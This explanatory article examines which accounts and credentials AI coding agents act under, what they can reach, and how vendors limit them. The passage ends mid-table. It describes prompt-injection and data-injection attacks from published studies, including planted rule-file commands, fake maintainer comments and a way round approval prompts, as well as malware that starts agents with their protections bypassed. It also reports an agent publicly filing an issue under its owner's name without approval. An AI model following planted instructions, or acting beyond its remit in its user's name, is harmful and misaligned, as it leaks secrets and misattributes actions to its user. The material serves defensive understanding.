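# Identity models for AI coding agents: who developer-run, platform-run and pipeline-run agents act as, and what they can reach

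## What it means for a coding agent to act as someone

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository (a project's files and their history), run commands and change code over several steps. Most of this needs permission from another system, such as a code host like GitHub, a cloud provider or a package registry. These systems only accept changes from an identified account, so the agent always works under one. In an editor or terminal, it is usually the developer's own account. In a vendor's cloud it is more often a bot's, and in an automated build it is one that exists for the build job. The choice of account determines how much harm a mistaken or manipulated agent can do, and whose name appears in the records afterwards.

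You can't tell which account a coding agent acts as from the product's name alone. Anthropic offers its agent Claude Code in the terminal, in editors, on the web, on phones, in Slack and in build pipelines, and the account it uses can differ between them.

### Identity, credential, scope and lifetime

At an invented firm with 40 repositories, a developer named Ana can write to 25 of them. Her laptop holds a personal access token, a credential that a user creates to let software act as that user. Hers lasts 90 days and covers all 25 repositories. She also has a role in the firm's staging cloud, where the firm tries out releases, and a token for publishing its packages. She wants to give an agent the small job of fixing a failing date-parsing test in the "billing" repository.

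An *identity* is the account a system uses to check permission for an action and to record it, in this case Ana's user account on the code host. A *credential* is the secret or signed token that proves an identity to a service. The host treats any request made with Ana's token as hers, including requests from an agent running in her terminal.

The *permission scope* of a credential is the set of actions it allows and resources it covers. A token that acts as Ana can have a narrower scope than her account but never a wider one, so an agent holding it can reach only what both the token and her account allow. Mistral, the French AI company, applies this rule to its cloud agent Vibe Code Web, according to its *GitHub repositories and permissions*. The agent works through a GitHub App, an integration that an account owner installs on chosen repositories. The agent's token allows an action only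 if the user has permission for it and the owner has granted that permission to the App.

*Lifetime* is how long the credential keeps working, and therefore how long a stolen copy stays useful. Ana's token works for 90 days wherever it ends up. In Amp, a coding agent that can run in cloud machines known as orbs, every Git command that contacts GitHub fetches a current short-lived token, which Amp never writes to disk. The short lifetime limits later use of a stolen token, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do while it is working. An agent in an orb can push to any repository that the user's GitHub connection can write to, including ones unrelated to the task.

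### One push, three names

Suppose the agent has fixed Ana's test. It saves the change with `git commit` and sends it to the host with `git push`. The host checks identity only at the push.

Git creates the commit entirely on the machine where the agent runs. It records an author and a committer, each with a name and an email address. GitHub's *Using a verified email address in your GPG key* defines the author as the person who wrote the code, and the committer is the person who added the commit to the tree. Git takes both identities from environment variables if someone has set them, and otherwise from the settings `user.name` and `user.email`. If those are missing too, it uses a general email variable, and then the machine's own user name and mail hostname. Nobody verifies these values, and according to the Git manual, the name "has no effect on authentication". An agent in Ana's terminal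 will therefore commit as "Ana" unless someone configures it otherwise, and setting one environment variable is enough to put anybody else's name on its commits.

The host requires a credential for the push. It identifies the account as Ana's from the token, then checks whether that account may write to "billing" and whether any rule protects the branch. By default it does not compare the account with the author in the commit. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, Jen logs in with her own GitHub credentials and pushes a commit that carries the tutorial writer's name and email. GitHub shows the writer as the author, with a link to the writer's profile. It adds the link only because the email in the commit matches the email on an account. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* notes that the link does not give the person named access to the repository.

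Amp has separate settings for the account that pushes commits and the name that appears as the commit author. Pushes can come from the account of the person who started the work or from Amp's bot account. A team can have the bot push commits that name Ana as the author, or have Ana's account push commits that name Amp. In both cases, someone who reads only the author line will be wrong about whose access the agent used.

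Git has no field for the person who gave the task, so vendors have improvised. Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub runs on its own infrastructure, appears as the author of its commits, with the person who started the task as co-author. Since March 2026, its commit messages have also included a link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Amp adds a line with the address of the conversation that produced the change.

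A co-author line is only text in the commit message, and anyone who follows GitHub's *Required co-author information* can type one, so how far to trust it depends on who wrote the commit. GitHub signs its cloud agent's commits, which is good evidence that the agent made them and that nobody has altered them since. The same line in an unsigned commit from Ana's laptop is much less trustworthy.

Sometimes an agent starts work without anyone assigning it a task at the time. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that users can set up to start Copilot on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as a new issue. GitHub then attributes the work to whoever created the automation, who may have set it up months earlier and never seen the issue.

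### The credential that pays for the model

An agent usually also needs a credential for the language model, separate from the one it uses for the repository. The model credential determines who pays for the computation and which company receives the prompts. People confuse the two credentials because a single login sometimes covers both.

In Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal, the login to the agent can be separate from the credentials its commands use. A user can connect it to another company's model with that company's key, and then doesn't need to log in to GitHub, according to GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents. The user loses some features that depend on GitHub, such as handing a session over to the cloud agent. But if the user's laptop has working Git credentials, a command that the agent runs there can still use them to push to the user's repositories, even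 when the user is signed out of Copilot.

A credential for model usage may also give no access to code, so an invoice for that usage is poor evidence of whose access an agent had. Claude Code has a type of long-lived token that works only for inference (calls to the model) and, according to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, cannot open a remote-control session. A thief with that token could run up usage on someone's subscription but could not use it to push code. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the usage counts against the user's plan, while Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential encrypted on separate servers, where a proxy attaches it to each request.

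### Three models and four questions

Most coding agents fit one of three identity models. A *developer-run agent* works in an editor or terminal as the developer's own process. A *platform-run agent* works in a vendor's cloud at a user's request, normally under a bot or service account, which is a non-human account that belongs to an application or organisation. A *pipeline-run agent* starts from a CI/CD workflow, a set of automated jobs that build, test and release software when code or issues change. Each job runs on a machine called a *runner* and automatically receives its own credential, the *workflow token*, which GitHub calls GITHUB_TOKEN.

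| Question | Developer-run agent | Platform-run agent | Pipeline-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The developer, at the keyboard | A user who assigns it an issue or writes to it; sometimes a schedule or event | A workflow, when code or issues change or on a schedule |
| Where does it run? | On the developer's machine | In the vendor's cloud, usually on a temporary machine | On a CI/CD runner |
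| Whose credential does it hold? | The developer's own | Usually a bot's or service account's, often short-lived | The workflow token, plus any secrets the job receives |
| Whose name appears? | The developer's | Usually the bot's, with the requester as co-author | Usually the automation account behind the workflow token |

Together, the answers describe the agent's *exposure*, meaning what someone could read, change or leak through it if it makes a mistake or is manipulated, and who is in a position to manipulate it. The credential limits what the agent can change on other systems. The place where it runs affects what else it can reach, which on Ana's laptop includes the staging role and the publishing token as well as the code. Knowing who can start the agent, or put text in front of it, shows where an attack could come from. The name that appears gives no protection by itself, but it is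 the starting point for *attribution*, the record of which agent performed an action and which person asked for it.

### Classifying an unfamiliar product

The table shows which answers to the four questions usually occur together. Many products combine them differently, and for those it helps to answer each question separately before choosing a label.

With Claude Code's Remote Control feature, a developer's phone only relays messages to a session on the developer's own machine. Anthropic describes the app as a client, not a place where code runs. The commands, files and Git credential stay on the developer's machine, so this is a developer-run agent, even though it looks like a cloud service. The same tab of the app also starts cloud sessions, which are platform-run, so controlling a session from the app does not determine which kind it is. Channels, a related feature, calls for more caution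 because, according to Anthropic, it feeds events from a chat app such as Telegram or Discord into a session on the developer's machine. The agent reacts to those events while running alongside the developer's own credentials.

Some cloud agents act as the user instead of using a bot account. Mistral's Vibe Code Web pushes with a token that acts as the user, so the user's name is on the pull request (the proposal to merge the change). Claude Code can use a token the user already has. When the user runs `/web-setup` in the terminal and confirms, the command sends Anthropic the token that GitHub's own command-line tool holds, and the user's cloud sessions can then work in any repository that token covers. If the user connects through the browser instead, the sessions can't reach private repositories until someone installs Anthropic's GitHub App on them. Disconnecting later deletes Anthropic's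 copy of the token, but the token remains valid until the user revokes it on GitHub. If Ana sets up Claude Code from the terminal and her command-line tool uses her personal access token, the agent moves off her laptop and away from her staging role and publishing token, but it can still reach all 25 repositories. It is best described as a platform-run agent with a developer's credential, and a reviewer should judge its reach by the credential. GitLab's composite identity falls between a user's identity and a bot account, because its token names both a user and a service account and allows only what both may do.

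Copilot cloud agent is a platform-run agent, even though it runs on GitHub Actions, the service that also executes GitHub's CI/CD jobs. A user's request normally starts it, it commits as Copilot, and GitHub restricts it to one repository and one branch. It receives only the secrets that someone has added to a separate environment for Copilot, not the Actions secrets that the organisation or repository keeps for its builds. An agent is pipeline-run when the firm's own workflow starts it and gives it the job's token, whichever company made the model.

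The same coding agent can act as a different account when an organisation hosts it itself. When an organisation runs Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own runners, its operators configure how pushes work. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, a customer reported that he had given his virtual machines a read-only Git key for checking out code, and the agent tried to commit with it. According to the reply, agents on Cursor's own machines push with an installation token, a short-lived credential that acts as a GitHub App on the repositories where the App is installed, while self-hosted workers authenticate differently. The vendor's description of its cloud version is therefore not enough to establish which account a self-hosted agent uses. The quickest check is to have the agent push a throwaway branch and look up which account the Git host recorded for the push.

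### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives Ana's request and the repository's contents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which sentences have Ana's authority. Someone who can open an issue on "billing" might describe the date bug accurately, then ask whoever fixes it to paste the machine's environment variables into a comment, supposedly to help with debugging. GitHub acknowledges this risk for its cloud agent. It removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing on an issue, and it never shows the agent comments from people without write access. Removing hidden text doesn't stop a plausible request written visibly in the issue, because the agent has to read such requests to do its job.

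A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term is much older than coding agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the file with the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had write permission, even though the user had no right to touch the file. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed passing the program a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that users could hand over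 only files they were entitled to use.

Ana's agent is in the same position as the compiler, with the added problem that it can follow instructions in the text it reads, which the compiler never did with the files it compiled. If a comment in an issue leads the agent to publish a package, the registry receives a valid token from Ana's account and cannot detect that a stranger's comment prompted the request. Better models may follow such comments less often, but a credential that can only write to one branch of "billing" would stop the agent from publishing a package whichever model it uses.

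## Running an agent in the editor or terminal: what it inherits from the developer

When Ana starts a coding agent in her terminal, the operating system runs it under her user ID, as it does her text editor. The system checks that ID whenever the agent tries to open a file or start a program, so the agent can read her files without a login of its own. Every command the agent runs also carries her user ID. Ana only asked it to fix one failing test in "billing", but the system's checks don't depend on the task, so the agent can reach far more than the fix requires.

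### What the agent process receives

Files matter most, because many of the other credentials are stored in them. The agent can open any file Ana can, including her copies of other repositories and the hidden configuration files in her home directory, where command-line tools keep their settings and often their tokens. macOS asks for permission before a program opens certain folders, such as Documents, but the permission applies to the terminal application. If Ana has already given her terminal access, an agent running inside it needs no further permission.

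The agent inherits environment variables, which are named values that a process copies from the program that started it, without opening a file. If Ana's shell stores her package-publishing token in one whenever she opens a terminal, an agent started there has the token as soon as it starts, and so does each command it runs. An agent started from a terminal without the variable doesn't inherit the token, but it may still be able to read the configuration file that sets it.

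Git can also prove Ana's identity with an SSH key, a private file whose matching public key she has registered with the code host. She may have encrypted the file with a passphrase. To avoid retyping it, developers often load the key into a background program called an SSH agent, which signs login requests for them. Any process running as Ana can normally get signatures from that program. A coding agent can therefore push with a key it can't decrypt itself, and log in to any server that accepts that key.

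GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, works much the same way. Ana logs in once, and afterwards any process of hers that runs `gh` acts as her. Her personal access token covers 25 repositories, but a standard `gh` login covers every repository her account can reach, unless her organisation restricts it. The login also lets the agent open issues and post comments on public projects unrelated to her firm.

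Ana's staging role is configured in a profile that the cloud provider's command-line tool reads. If the profile holds a permanent key, the agent can use the role for as long as the key exists. If Ana signs in through a browser each morning, the agent can use the role until that session expires.

Keychains and browsers are a partial exception. The macOS keychain can prompt Ana for approval before it releases a stored password to an unfamiliar program. But the agent rarely needs the password itself, because it can run Git, which already has permission to fetch it. If Ana connects the agent to her own browser profile, it also has access to every site where she is logged in.

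The agent may also have tokens for other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as an issue tracker or a database, and an *MCP server* is a program that connects the agent to one of these tools. Many MCP servers need a token, which the developer often puts in a configuration file. Astrix, a security vendor, examined more than 5,200 public repositories in 2025 and found that 53% of MCP servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password.

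If the token is stored in plain text, others besides the agent can read it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists other users of a shared machine, attackers who exploit a file-reading flaw in unrelated software, and anyone with access to a badly configured cloud backup. The token also determines who the agent acts as at the other service. If a colleague gave Ana a shared database token, the agent acts there as the token's owner, and Ana may not appear in the database's log.

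Some of the best evidence of how many credentials a developer's machine holds comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread in November 2025 through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and stole secrets from machines that installed them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the data from 6,943 machines and identified 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one configuration file leaves the other copies in place. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and its sample isn't a survey of laptops, since 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners and all of them had installed an infected package.

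### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Two controls usually limit this access. With *command approval*, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. A *sandbox* is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a process, such as allowing it to write only inside the project folder or blocking its network access. Unlike approval, which depends on Ana's judgement at each prompt, a sandbox works whether or not she is watching.

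The main products had different defaults in early 2026. Claude Code asked before editing a file or running a command that did more than read, and its sandbox was off until the user enabled it. Copilot CLI also relied on approval, and asked the first time it tried to use a tool that could change or execute files. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, relied more on its sandbox. In a folder under version control, it edited files and ran commands without asking, but it had to ask before writing outside the project or using the network. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had moved to a similar arrangement on macOS in October 2025, with a list of allowed commands that could run outside the sandbox.

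Vendors often revise these defaults, so anyone setting up an agent should check the installed version. Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, now recommends the tool's newer auto mode over hand-maintained lists of permitted commands, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

Neither limit changes the agent's identity. A push that Ana approves still goes out under her account. A sandbox without network access stops the push, but a command she lets run outside the sandbox has her full access again. Sandboxes also tend to restrict writing more than reading. In early 2026, the default sandbox settings in Claude Code and Codex let commands read most of the disk, including the usual locations of SSH keys and cloud profiles. A sandbox for shell commands may not cover MCP servers, since they run as separate programs with their own tokens.

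### An issue filed in its owner's name

An agent can misuse its owner's identity even when no attacker is involved. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, Balić describes leaving Codex to work overnight on firmware that stalled while starting up in Wokwi, a hardware emulator. He had given the agent the emulator's tools and the GitHub command line so that it could keep testing on its own. When it made no progress, it filed a bug report in Wokwi's public repository under Balić's name. He learned of it in the morning, and when the maintainer asked whether he had solved the problem, he had to explain that he hadn't written the report.

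Balić had put the agent in a virtual machine, which protects the rest of a computer from whatever happens inside. This didn't protect his GitHub account, because the agent could use his GitHub login from inside the machine. Balić said the report was good, with logs from both the failing firmware and a working example. But it also contained file paths and details of his environment, which could have been confidential on a proprietary project.

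He suggests giving the agent its own bot account, among other changes. That would have put the right name on the issue but not prevented it, since a bot account can usually open issues on public repositories too. He considers an approval step the most important change, so that an agent may draft a public post but a person has to publish it.

### Tests with planted instructions

Some of the text that developers import from other people goes straight to the agent as guidance. A *rule file*, for example, tells the agent which coding conventions to follow, and many developers copy theirs from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a rule file contains malicious instructions. Their test system, AIShellJack, has 314 such instructions covering 70 known attack techniques, such as stealing passwords or creating hidden accounts. They put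 each instruction in a rule file, asked the agent to refactor a project according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran.

The highest attack success rate, 84%, came from Cursor in a mode that selects the language model automatically, so it can't be attributed to a particular model. On the project where the researchers compared products, Cursor's automatic mode ran the attacker's commands in 83.4% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 69.1% of cases in Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot, which suggests that the product matters as well as the model. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and both named models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

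The researchers also let both products run any command without approval, so the figures measure how often a model follows a planted instruction when nobody is checking. They counted partial matches as successes, but in a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the successful attacks had done everything the attacker wanted. They ran each test only once, and the wording of the instruction made a large difference. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, removing the heading that marked the instruction as a mandatory first step reduced the successes from 15 to none.

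The results for credentials are the most relevant to Ana. In Cursor's automatic mode, attacks that sought credentials succeeded 68% of the time on average across five projects. Attacks succeeded least often overall against Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it still complied with 11 of the 14 instructions to look for unprotected credentials, such as passwords in files or private keys.

Liu and colleagues then tried to get around command approval by telling the agent to write the harmful action into a source file. In 88% of 314 attempts, the resulting file contained it. Ana normally runs the project's code as part of her work, so she might well approve a command to run the file, or run it herself. The researchers did not test how many developers would notice the harmful action.

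Prompts can also mislead the person who reads them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that the agent mistakes for trusted data. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix from a GitHub issue, but only if the project's maintainer proposed it. The agents tested generally refused commands from unknown commenters, so the attacker writes a comment that imitates the format in which the agent receives comments, making part of it look like a separate comment from the maintainer. GitHub still records the true author, but the model misreads where one comment ends and the next begins.

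The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, even though all three asked for approval before running the attacker's command. Codex runs many commands in its sandbox without asking, so Choi and colleagues oversimplify when they write that all three tools ask before any shell command by default. But reading a GitHub issue requires network access, which would normally trigger a prompt in Codex. Next to the approval request, the user saw the agent's explanation that the fix came from the maintainer. The researchers infer that users would be likely to approve the command, but they did not measure how often developers do.

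In a related attack, all three agents merged a malicious pull request. The attacker had written a fake code review record into the pull request's description, and the agents mistook it for their own earlier work.

Choi and colleagues tested the technique on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, using simulated office tasks such as email and banking. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, while the disguised data succeeded in 49.1%. Newer models may therefore be much better at ignoring the kind of attack that Liu and colleagues tested but still be vulnerable to this one. However, office tasks are only indirect evidence about coding.

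One defence in the study stopped every attack. It tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that depend on untrusted data. But with it, the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%, which is a large loss for a tool Ana uses to get work done.

### Credentials that end up in public files

Approving a command can create a copy of a secret. When a user answers a Claude Code prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the command contains a password, the file does too, and anyone who commits the file publishes the password with the code.

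Apiiro, an application security vendor, found 104,185 public copies of these files in 103,617 GitHub repositories, and 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of those repositories, or about 2%, according to Cybernews. The secrets included database passwords and administrator keys for cloud services. Cherny replied that Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have created and committed these copies by hand. Apiiro answered that this protection applies only on the original machine and isn't copied with the project. It also found that Claude had co-authored the relevant commit in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets. This counts against the idea that people did all of this without the agent, though it doesn't establish who decided to include the file.

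The same file also ends up in package registries. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages, 428 of which contained it. Of those 428 files, 33 contained credentials. Lakera, like Apiiro, is a security vendor and could examine only published files, so neither count shows how many developers have a secret in a settings file that never left their laptop.

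MCP configuration files have a similar problem. Hush Security, also a vendor, analysed around 82,000 of them on GitHub and found a credential written directly into 12% of the places where one could go, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. The other places were empty or held something else, such as a reference to an environment variable or a secrets manager. About 24% of the exposed credentials were of types designed to give broad access and never expire. Hush did not test the credentials, so some may not have worked. It also searched only the default branches of public repositories and left out forks, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

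GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which tell developers to put the key directly in the file.

GitGuardian's most widely quoted figure is that 3.2% of public commits naming Claude Code as co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. The December rate is the better guide to how the tool behaves now. The annual figure is higher than even the August peak, so GitGuardian probably calculated the annual and monthly figures differently.

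The comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the additional leaks. From April, its commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits, so each had more lines where a secret could appear, and the people who use it may differ from other developers. The sample leaves out private repositories and any commit without the co-author line. GitGuardian stresses that a developer still decides what to accept and push.

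### When malware uses the agent

Attackers stole the token that the makers of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, used to publish packages on npm. On 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, describes a script in the packages that ran during installation and searched the developer's machine for sensitive data. The script tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository through the GitHub command line.

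JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) adds that the malware started the agents with an option that bypasses their built-in protections. The malware could do this because an approval prompt is a setting of the agent, and any program running as Ana can start the agent with different settings. The prompt protects her from mistakes by an agent she started herself, but not from other software on her machine.

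It is less clear how much the agents contributed. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware attempted to use them, not how often it succeeded. The script already ran with the user's permissions and could have searched the same files without the agents. The upload depended much more directly on the inherited identity, since the attackers used the victims' own GitHub logins to publish the stolen data and needed no account of their own. Strumpflohner advises anyone affected to check their GitHub security log for unexpected repositories and to revoke the GitHub command line's access. Nx also reviewed how its own engineers manage tokens and run the GitHub command line.

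### The case for using the developer's identity

Despite these risks, running an agent this way has advantages. Ana can watch it work, stop it when it makes a mistake and read the change before she commits it. A cloud agent may work for an hour before she sees any result. The local agent also has her uncommitted changes and her working test setup, which can be tedious to recreate elsewhere.

Her firm needs no new accounts either. Each bot account would need an owner, permissions and a credential that somebody could leak. The firm already manages Ana's access, and its rules about who may change which branch apply to the agent automatically. When she leaves and the firm closes her accounts, the agent loses the access it had through them, though a shared token in an MCP file would still work. It is also clear who is responsible for each change.

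These advantages depend on Ana paying attention. People who see dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, and the "don't ask again" option exists because the prompts are tiresome. Balić was asleep when his agent filed its report. If Ana leaves the agent running unattended, she loses the supervision that justified giving it her identity, but the agent can still reach everything in her account.

For the date-parsing fix, Ana can reduce what the agent inherits without creating another account. She can start it from a terminal without the publishing token, sign out of the staging role, and turn on a sandbox that blocks access to the network and the folders holding her keys. The agent can still edit the code and, if the project's dependencies are already installed, run the test. Ana then reads the change and pushes it herself.

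## Running an agent in a vendor's cloud: the bot account and its limits

Ana could also give the failing date test to an agent that doesn't run on her laptop. If she assigns the issue to Copilot, GitHub starts Copilot cloud agent on a temporary machine, where it works under Copilot's own account. The agent can't reach her SSH keys, staging role or publishing token, which stay on the laptop. Its access depends on what GitHub gives the session and on how her firm has configured it.

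On Business and Enterprise plans, the agent is off until an administrator enables it. After that, GitHub makes it available in every repository that an administrator hasn't opted out. Ana's firm could easily enable it for all 40 repositories when it only meant to try it on one.

### Whose request the agent follows

Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent there. Suppose Marek, who works in customer support and can read "billing" but not change it, reported the bug, and Ana assigned his issue to Copilot. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure* (Zhade, 2025) explains that GitHub treats the directive as coming from the person who assigned the issue, here Ana, rather than the person who filed it. The agent works within the permissions of whoever started it, and the record names that person alongside Copilot.

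This makes Ana responsible for the session, but Marek wrote much of what the agent reads. A comment he added later would not reach the agent, since he has no write access, but his description of the bug does because it is the task. In Zhade's example, an attacker hides instructions in an issue, and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot without seeing them. GitHub tries to prevent this by removing hidden text and showing the user which files the agent drew on. Ana still has to read the visible text as instructions as well as a bug report, which she probably won't do if she assigns twenty issues at once.

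In a group chat, it's less clear who is giving the instructions. According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent also takes tasks from Slack and Microsoft Teams, where teammates can add context and steer a session. A firm that allows this should test whether someone without write access to the repository can steer the agent from the same thread.

### One repository and one branch

On the temporary machine, the agent can search the code, edit it and run the tests. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and nobody can extend it. For each task the agent can change one repository, push to one branch and open one pull request. For Ana's issue, GitHub creates a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. If she had mentioned `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent could have pushed to that pull request's branch instead.

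The agent can't run `git push`. It can only use a simple push operation that GitHub provides, and the firm's branch rules apply to what it pushes. By default, its token works only in the repository where the session runs, so, as GitHub points out, the agent needs another credential to fetch the firm's private packages. If the agent followed a malicious instruction planted in Marek's issue, it could do far more damage with Ana's personal access token than with its own token.

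The limit to one repository restricts what the agent can change more strictly than what it can read. An administrator can configure MCP servers that let the agent read issues or code elsewhere in the organisation. The agent might then copy something from a restricted repository into a pull request on "billing", where Marek can read it.

Some branch rules block the agent completely. If "billing" accepts commits only from named authors, Copilot can't create or update a pull request there. GitHub's remedy is to add Copilot to the ruleset's bypass list. This exempts it from every rule in that set, so an administrator should first move the author rule into its own ruleset.

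Before the agent finishes, GitHub scans the new code for vulnerabilities and secrets and checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious flaws. The agent then tries to fix any problems. These checks are on by default and need no extra licence. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* extends them to Claude and Codex when they run as agents inside GitHub. The checks can catch a password in the new code, but they don't show what the agent read or sent elsewhere during the session.

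The agent opens a draft pull request, which it can't approve or merge. Ana can't approve it either, because she asked for it. By default, the firm's build workflows don't run on it until someone with write access allows them to.

The repository also contains files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. An agent working on a date test could propose a change to these files, and so to its own future instructions. GitHub recommends a rule requiring a specific team to review such changes.

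### The secrets it receives

If Ana's test needs a package from the firm's private registry, the agent needs a credential for that registry. The firm can add one to Agents secrets, a separate store for Copilot. GitHub doesn't give the agent the firm's Actions secrets, or its secrets for hosted development environments and automatic dependency updates, according to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*. The firm can therefore keep the key that deploys "billing" to production away from the agent by storing it in Actions secrets.

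Agents secrets normally reach the agent as environment variables, so every command it runs can read them. GitHub masks their values in the session log, which hides them from people who read the log but doesn't stop the agent from writing a secret to a file or sending it somewhere. If a secret's name starts with `COPILOT_MCP_`, GitHub gives it only to MCP servers. A token that only an MCP server needs should have this prefix.

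An organisation can also share one secret among several repositories, so administrators don't have to configure each one separately. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced this option in May. The option also makes it easy to share a secret with repositories that don't need it. If the owner of Ana's organisation chooses "All repositories" for the registry token, Copilot sessions in all 40 repositories receive it, even if only six use private packages. The owner can select those six instead.

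A session may use a second GitHub token before the agent starts. Firms can define setup steps that prepare the machine, for example by installing dependencies. These steps use GITHUB_TOKEN, the ordinary workflow token, and developers can set its permissions in the setup file. GitHub notes that the firm's default permissions for GITHUB_TOKEN don't affect the agent's own token, so an administrator who tightens those defaults hasn't restricted the agent.

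### The firewall and the end of the session

GitHub puts the agent behind a firewall to make it harder for the agent to leak code or secrets. The firewall always allows the addresses that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. By default, it also allows common sources for operating system packages, container images, programming libraries, security certificates and test browsers. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Ana should take such a warning seriously, because a fix for a date test has little reason to contact an unfamiliar website.

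According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. The *Comment and Control* research, covered in the section on pipeline attacks, includes an attack on Copilot. Zhade explains that GitHub deliberately lets MCP server traffic through automatically to balance security with usability. The agent's ordinary commands can't access a token with the `COPILOT_MCP_` prefix, but the MCP server that receives it can contact any address.

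Data can also leave through permitted addresses. Some package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and the agent must be able to write to its own pull request. If it copied a secret there, Ana's colleagues could see it, and so could anyone else if the repository were public.

By default, each repository's administrators can change the firewall settings or turn the firewall off. The organisation can instead make these decisions for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*. Organisation-wide control is probably better for Ana's firm than relying on 40 separate settings pages.

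GitHub revokes the agent's token when the session ends. With the 59-minute limit, a thief has less than an hour to use a stolen copy. GitHub doesn't revoke Agents secrets, so the registry token, if leaked, would keep working until it expired or someone replaced it.

### Sessions in a cloud sandbox

A session can run on GitHub Actions or in a *cloud sandbox*, a lighter environment that starts faster and lets the user resume the work later from another device. GitHub gives the agent both Agents secrets and ordinary configuration variables on Actions, but only the secrets in a sandbox.

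When a user stops a sandbox, GitHub saves a snapshot of its files, environment variables and unfinished work, and keeps it until the user deletes the session. The snapshot could therefore include any secret that was in an environment variable at the time.

It is less certain whether the firewall applies to the sandboxes. GitHub describes them as a public preview that shares its policy configuration with Copilot cloud agent, but according to the firewall documentation, the firewall applies only in the Actions environment. An administrator can test this by having an agent in a sandbox try to contact an address that isn't on the firewall's allowlist.

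Users enter a sandbox with their existing Copilot CLI login, but a different account may push the code. The test with a throwaway branch works here too.

### GitHub's six rules

Zhade gives three main reasons for these restrictions. An agent with internet access might leak data, it might be unclear on whose authority it acted, and an attacker might manipulate it with planted text. GitHub responded with six rules for the agents it hosts:

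- Make all the context that guides the agent visible to the user.
- Put the agent behind a firewall.
- Give it only the sensitive information it needs.
- Let it make no irreversible change without a person's involvement.
- Attribute its actions to both the agent and the person who started it.
- Take context only from authorised users.

The rules on context are meant to keep malicious instructions away from the agent. The firewall, the limited secrets and the human check on changes matter most when those rules fail. This division is sensible because Choi and colleagues showed that agents that refuse ordinary planted commands may still believe false data.

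The weakest point is the rule about irreversible changes. Under this rule, GitHub requires a person to do things like merge code. A network request that leaks a secret is just as irreversible, but nobody approves the agent's requests one by one, and the firewall has the gaps described above.

Several of the rules are also only defaults. An administrator can turn off the firewall, let workflows run without approval or give the agent MCP servers with access to other repositories, so judging a firm's setup requires checking its settings. Zhade's article is a vendor's explanation of its own design and contains no measurements of how well the rules work.

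### How other cloud agents compare

GitHub hosts the code and runs the agent, so it can more easily issue a token limited to one repository and one session. Other vendors have to connect to the code host from outside. In the table below, a dash marks a point that a buyer should ask the vendor about or test.

| Agent | Account that pushes | Where the repository credential is | Repositories and branches | Network access | Name on the work |
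|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot's | In a session token that GitHub revokes at the end | One repository and one branch | Permitted addresses only, by default | Copilot, with the requester as co-author |
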